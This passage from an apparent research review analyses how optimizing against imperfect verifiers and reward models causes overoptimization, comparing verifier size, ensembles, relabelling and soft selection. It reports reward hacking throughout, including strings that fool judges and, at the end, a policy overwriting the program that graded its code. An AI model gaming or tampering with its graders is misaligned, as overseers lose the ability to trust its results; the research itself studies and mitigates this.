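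The researchers then assigned a benefit of 1 to each correct program, a penalty to each wrong program that passed the tests, and zero to no answer. When the penalty was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to try. For some models, the share of wrong programs among those that passed grew quickly with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and the remaining ones were more likely to produce false positives.

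An invented example shows how this produces a peak. Suppose 60% of tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of a correct program per attempt and no false positives. The other 40% are hard, with a 1% chance of a correct program per attempt and a 2% chance of a wrong one that passes. Wrong programs make up 2.6% of those that pass after one attempt and 26% after 100. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is 7 attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is 4. Accuracy never falls, so a study that counts only correct answers would report no onset, even though a user harmed by bugs would see an early one.

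### Rarer blind spots or fewer of them

The difference between postponing a collapse and making it smaller is easiest to see in a simple model. The model is illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose that a share q of problems has a blind spot, and that on those problems each sample has a chance e of being a wrong solution that outscores every correct one. On all other problems, the verifier picks a correct solution once there are enough samples. Late in the search, accuracy is about

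1 − q + q(1 − e)^N.

| Blind spots | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.2, e = 0.002 | 0.964 | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| q = 0.2, e = 0.0002 | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.827 | 0.800 |
| q = 0.05, e = 0.002 | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| q = 0.2, e = 0.0005 | 0.990 | 0.921 | 0.801 | 0.800 |

Cutting e from 0.002 to 0.0002 shifts the whole decline to ten times as many samples, or 2.3 nats further, but accuracy still falls to the same floor of 0.80. Cutting q from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the floor to 0.95.

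The last two rows are almost identical at 100 samples. Early in the decline, accuracy falls by about q·e per sample, so a verifier with a quarter as many blind spots has nearly the same accuracy as one whose blind spots are each a quarter as common. Their accuracies diverge only as N approaches 1/e. An experiment that stops soon after the peak can show that the decline has slowed, but not whether the floor has risen.

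e will differ between problems. If it ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, average accuracy would fall gradually over several powers of ten, even though accuracy on each affected problem would drop fairly quickly. A smooth average curve, like those Gao and colleagues fitted, could therefore result from many separate collapses.

Lowering e should help less under reinforcement learning, because training makes rare errors more common once they are rewarded, but removing the blind spot still eliminates the problem.

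### Where reinforcement learning ends up

Dorner and colleagues give a reason to expect a plateau here too. Suppose the reward is 1 for answers the verifier scores above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and training penalizes drift from the starting model. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal policy comes to produce only accepted answers, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. Its accuracy therefore levels off at the verifier's precision on the starting model's output.

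Actual training need not end there. Without the penalty, a policy that writes only accepted errors earns as much as one that writes only correct answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how a policy moves between these outcomes when the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let A be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and h the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct answers is A(1 − h). It falls when

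A · (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) · (rate of increase of A).

For example, if A rises from 60% to 70% while h rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers drops from 54% to 49%.

Two effects drive h. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so growth in their share tends to reinforce itself. The second effect depends on what correct answers have in common with the errors. If an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more, h grows faster, but this effect can also shrink h. The verifier's starting precision alone therefore doesn't determine the floor. Training could still collapse with a verifier that has few false positives at the start, and could recover with one that has more.

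### Which pattern the results fit

So far, increasing only the verifier's size appears to postpone the decline more than change its shape. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which larger non-reasoning judges delayed severe reward hacking but never prevented it. This is consistent with larger judges having blind spots that are harder to exploit but still present. However, this is a single study, and its gold judge could also make mistakes.

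Several other comparisons show a decline under the weaker verifier and none under the stronger one. Rafailov and colleagues saw no decline with their largest model under one training method, nor did Plesner and colleagues with their larger code judge or Mahmoud and colleagues with their stronger rubric judge. Each result could mean that the stronger verifier prevented the decline or that the run ended before the decline began. The two rubric judges differed more in how often they made mistakes than in the kinds of mistakes they made, which is also mild evidence that the stronger judge only postponed the decline.

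Changing the labels or the way a verifier reaches its score has changed the decline more visibly. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiment, new training labels changed how the policy exploited a process verifier of the same size, but didn't stop the exploitation. Kim and colleagues' transformer verifier no longer showed a drop on olympiad problems, at least up to 64 samples, when it processed all the candidates together. The reasoning judges whose policies never fell in gold score aren't good evidence that the decline was removed, because those policies had learned to produce outputs that the gold judge wrongly scored highly.

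There is also direct evidence that different models accept many of the same wrong answers. Iyengar analysed 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that, for a third of them, at least six of eight language model judges had accepted the answer. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points of accuracy at 64 samples.

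An answer convincing enough to pass most judges will probably pass a somewhat larger judge too. A better verifier may therefore mostly make errors rarer on MATH-500, while on GPQA it may have more room to raise the level to which performance falls. This is only suggestive, because the eight judges are not a series of sizes.

The question is open for best-of-N, because none of the size or data comparisons in the earlier sections tests two verifiers far enough past their peaks to measure the level at which performance stops falling.

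### Measurements that would tell them apart

The most direct test is to keep sampling well past the peak, ideally to at least ten times the number of samples at which the decline begins, and to report accuracy for each problem as well as the average. If a better verifier only postpones the decline, the problems that fail under a weaker verifier will eventually fail under the better one too, whereas if it changes the shape, some of them never will.

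This takes many samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing a wrong solution that appears with probability e, an experimenter needs about 3/e samples, or 15,000 per problem when e = 0.0002. This is feasible in mathematics because labelling solutions with an answer key costs almost nothing. Where labels are expensive, experimenters can label only the highest-scoring solutions. Comparing the share of correct answers in the top 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% shows whether that share is still rising with the score, and so whether a decline is coming.

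One large pool of scored and labelled solutions is enough to calculate the whole best-of-N curve, without a separate run for each N. Khalaf and colleagues already have suitable pools, which they used to test a method for choosing N. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with four random seeds each, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The same scores could be used to measure how the onset and the reliability of the top band change with training data, but not to detect a floor that appears only beyond 12,600 samples.

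Reinforcement learning needs correctness labels from outside the training loop. Moya and colleagues prove that even a full training record, with every answer, reward and gradient, can't guarantee that wrong answers that the verifier accepted will be detected. The record would be the same whether some accepted answers were wrong or all of them were right. Warning signs such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues found may still work in practice, but someone has to check them against independent labels first.

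When used to compare verifiers, those labels should also record the kind of error. If a policy trained against a larger verifier fails later but in the same way, the larger verifier has probably made an old blind spot harder to find. If a new error has replaced the old one, the later onset reflects the time the policy needed to find the new error.

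## Can verifier scaling keep pace with stronger generators and more search?

Larger verifiers can probably keep pace with wider best-of-N search, because optimization pressure grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. Stronger generators are a harder problem because their mistakes are more convincing, and a larger verifier doesn't reliably reject more of them. None of the studies below enlarges the verifier, the generator and the search together, so any answer has to combine separate results.

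### What happens when the generator gets stronger

Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold score, gained less, and took more training steps to reach a given KL divergence. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

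Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier solved significantly more problems than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking solutions thoroughly. If so, improving the generator would help more than improving the verifier.

The most worrying result comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, who had 15 models judge one another's solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every verifier showed the same pattern. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. (Errors in the answer key could explain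 part of the drop, because they make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes of a generator that is seldom wrong.)

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generators improved. With strong generators, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models from seven families on nine sets of problems. It measured verifier gain, the percentage of correct solutions among those the verifier accepts minus the percentage among all the generator's solutions. Among the newest models, the gain was largest when the generator and verifier came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked its own work.

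### Why these results are compatible

These studies measured different things. The position of the peak, the accuracy at a fixed amount of search, the share of wrong answers rejected, and the gain over using no verifier can each change independently.

If a verifier accepts a share T of correct solutions and a share F of wrong ones, the odds that an accepted solution is correct are the generator's odds of producing a correct solution multiplied by T/F. The table uses the two rejection rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B, and the other inputs are invented.

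| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before verification | 50% | 80% |
| Correct solutions accepted (T) | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong solutions accepted (F) | 32% | 83% |
| T/F | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Correct among accepted solutions | 74% | 83% |
| Gain from verification | 24 points | 3 points |

The verifier catches few of the strong generator's mistakes and barely improves its accuracy, but the strong generator still produces the better final answers, as in the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues. These numbers don't determine where accuracy peaks under best-of-N, because that depends on the few highest-scoring solutions.

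Gao and colleagues' result on policy size also comes from a narrow comparison of two policies, one five times the size of the other, trained on the same human demonstrations. If a reward model overrates long answers, either policy can easily write longer ones. Policy size could matter more for proofs, because writing a subtly wrong proof that a good verifier accepts probably takes more ability.

A stronger generator could also make overoptimization start earlier on a fixed set of problems, because more of them become easy for it. Overoptimization tends to start early on easy problems. For example, Lightman and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly on their easiest group.

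### Larger verifiers from the same family

A developer with a new base model will often build both the generator and the verifier from it. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that this can make verification less reliable. As verifiers grew, they rejected fewer correct solutions, but their false positive rates changed inconsistently and often rose. When models judged their own solutions or those of related models, the ones that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers.

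Lu and colleagues tested whether resemblance was the cause by measuring how similar two models' solutions were and comparing this with how the models judged each other. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Across 108 pairs from different families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose.

In the two Qwen families examined, reasoning training similarly made models better at verifying other families' solutions but worse at improving their own. Qwen3 models already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so a second check by the same model may mostly repeat the first.

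These models verified from a prompt alone, without special training. Training on labels can teach a verifier to reject errors that its base model accepts, so a trained verifier may do better than these results suggest.

Verifier gain can also overstate what more search will achieve. Lu and colleagues treat the share of accepted solutions that are correct as the accuracy a system would reach if it kept sampling until the verifier accepted a solution. This holds for a single problem, but pooling problems overweights the easy ones, which supply most of the accepted solutions. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% on the rest, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Of all accepted solutions, 82% are correct, but sampling until acceptance solves only 65% of the problems. Still, in their tests with up to ten attempts, verifier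 gain predicted fairly well which pairs of models would benefit most.

### What more search demands of the verifier

Under best-of-N, drawing ten times as many samples adds 2.3 nats of optimization. Delaying the onset of overoptimization by that much would take between 10 and 1,000 times as many labels, based on the earlier estimates for training data.

The trend with verifier size looks more favourable, but it depends heavily on how one extrapolates. In the size sweep by Gao and colleagues, the coefficient *b*, which bends the gold score downward, fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In an invented example where *a* stays at 1 and *b* falls from 0.25 to 0.16 over that range, *b* could have fallen by either 0.03 or 14% with each tenfold increase in size. The two versions never differ by much more than 2% within the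 sweep, a gap that noise could easily hide, but they predict very different onsets for verifiers much larger than those in the sweep.

| Verifier parameters | Onset if *b* keeps falling by 0.03 | Onset if *b* keeps falling by 14% | Onset if *b* stops falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.8 nats | 9.8 nats | 9.8 nats |
| 30 billion | 14.8 nats | 13.1 nats | 9.8 nats |
| 300 billion | 25.0 nats | 17.7 nats | 9.8 nats |
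| 3 trillion | 51.0 nats | 23.8 nats | 9.8 nats |

At 300 billion parameters, the onset comes at about 200 billion samples per problem under the first version and about 130 million under the second. The difference hardly matters for best-of-N, since even reaching 9.8 nats takes about 49,000 samples. But this example uses a law fitted to general instructions. Some of the mathematics verifiers in earlier sections peaked after tens or hundreds of samples, and nobody has fitted a comparable law for them.

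Reinforcement learning is harder for a verifier to keep pace with because, without a penalty for drift, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Ten times as much training therefore adds far more than 2.3 nats.

### Fresh labels on the optimized output

A developer can also delay the onset without a larger verifier, by collecting new labels on what the optimized policy writes and retraining the verifier. By the formula of Gao and colleagues, k such rounds raise the gold score at a given total distance d by

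b · d · ln k.

With b = 0.2 and d = 7.4, two rounds would add 1.0 to a gold score of 1.5, and four rounds would add 2.0. The formula leaves *a* unchanged, so relabelling would not reduce ordinary noise in the scores.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO, mostly with eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Gains were small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

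Training on labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. But the gold score also improved greatly when Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of data constant, so the source of the labels matters too.

Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable method, but the formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy, because it adds up the distances covered in each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, policies that had overoptimized early failed to recover, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The main benefit of relabelling may therefore be a better reward model for a fresh run rather than a way to extend the same run.

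Fresh labels can also target a known exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers found short strings that fooled a judge, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Average false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But a new search still found strings that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time.

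How often a developer needs fresh labels depends on how fast the policy learns the exploit. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted an exploitable flaw in a checker and sometimes substituted a perfect checker. They had to use the perfect checker every two steps to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the flaw.

### Several verifiers instead of one

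An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. With either rule, the gold score did not decline up to 12,500 samples, even with noisy labels. For 44-million-parameter models, the final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

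In reinforcement learning, these ensembles reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drift. A penalty of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

Shared errors limit how much an ensemble can achieve. If k verifiers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

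k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent verifiers. However large k becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring this above 2.6. On two of three datasets the best single judge clearly beat the majority vote of all nine, and on the third they were practically equal. The task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Many items were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable disagreements with that majority.

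Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate frontier judges, even those from different companies. If this holds generally, ensembles will become less useful as verifiers improve.

Experiments with small reward models don't show this decline. Coste and colleagues' ensembles still helped at 1.3 billion parameters. Of the methods Wolf and colleagues tried, ensembles gained the most when the reward models grew from 70 to 160 million parameters. The experiments also differ in whether they select among many samples. When a reward model picks from thousands of samples, one chance overrating can decide the winner, and an ensemble removes many of these flukes. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues tested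 judges on fixed sets of items, without such selection. An ensemble could therefore considerably delay the onset of overoptimization while hardly improving ordinary accuracy, but it can't remove an error that all its members share.

### More computation per verdict

A model judge can write several critiques of the same solution and average its verdicts. This reduces random error but makes the judge's systematic errors more consistent. Suppose a judge accepts a correct solution 80% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. With one verdict on each and ties broken at random, it prefers the wrong solution 40% of the time. With 32 verdicts on each, this falls to about 4%. But if the judge accepts the wrong solution 90% of the time, going from one verdict to 32 raises the chance that it prefers the wrong solution from 55% to about 87%.

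They also require a lot of compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) allowed each critique to be twice as long as a solution, so generating S solutions with V critiques each takes as much compute as generating S(1 + 2V) solutions. For 256 solutions with 32 critiques each, that is equivalent to 16,640 solutions. On 128 MATH problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama verifier needed 8 times as much compute as a majority vote to match its accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. On the hardest problems, the advantage was up to 30%.

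Fine-tuning the verifier reduced the compute needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16 compared with only prompting it. This is evidence that better training helps, but it doesn't show whether a larger verifier would.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget C between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. At least with this kind of verifier, a wider search needs more checking per solution. These figures describe the most efficient split and don't show where overoptimization begins.

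### Softer selection

Another option is to rely less on the highest scores. Soft best-of-N draws one of the N responses at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0 every response is equally likely, and at very high λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-N.

Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a method for choosing λ. It converts proxy scores to percentiles and searches for the λ at which percentile and true score are uncorrelated among the selected responses. At that point, selecting more strongly no longer raises the true score. The method needs true scores for a calibration sample, either from people or from a more expensive model.

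The test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and a proxy that was perfect except in its top 5%, where higher proxy scores meant lower true scores. The tuned method beat ordinary best-of-N by 10%, starting at about 50 samples.

Much of this advantage can come from avoiding an N that is too large. In a simple version of the test, the true score equals the proxy's percentile up to 0.95 and then falls in a straight line to zero at the top. Best-of-N reaches 0.72 at 6 samples and drops to 0.34 at 50. Soft selection from a very large pool reaches 0.70 at best, so it prevents the large drop but does no better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. HedgeTune can also find that N from the same calibration data. A developer would have to recalibrate for a stronger generator, because its highest-scoring answers may contain different mistakes.

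### When to rely on a larger verifier

The argument for larger verifiers is strongest for best-of-N with ordinary numbers of samples, where a larger verifier usually improves the chosen answer whether or not it changes when overoptimization begins. An ensemble can add to the gain. Larger verifiers are also more promising where checking is easier than solving. Lu and colleagues found higher verifier gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it.

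For long reinforcement learning runs, the evidence doesn't support relying on verifier size alone. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which a single symbol or a generic opening phrase fooled large judges. Average false positive rates reached 81% for Llama-3-70B, 67% for Qwen2.5-72B and 15% for GPT-4o, and larger judges were not reliably safer. A policy doesn't need to be very capable to learn such a trick. Labels on the policy's own output are probably a better use of money than more parameters, because they can correct the verifier's errors that the policy has found.

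The size trend could also break down entirely once policies can deliberately manipulate the verifier, as Gao and colleagues warned. A larger verifier offers no protection if the policy can change the verdict directly. Gupta and Joshi describe a simple case in which a policy could overwrite the program that graded its code. Early attempts failed and the policy returned to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, eventually exploited the grader in 99.9% of its answers and solved 1.2% of the problems.
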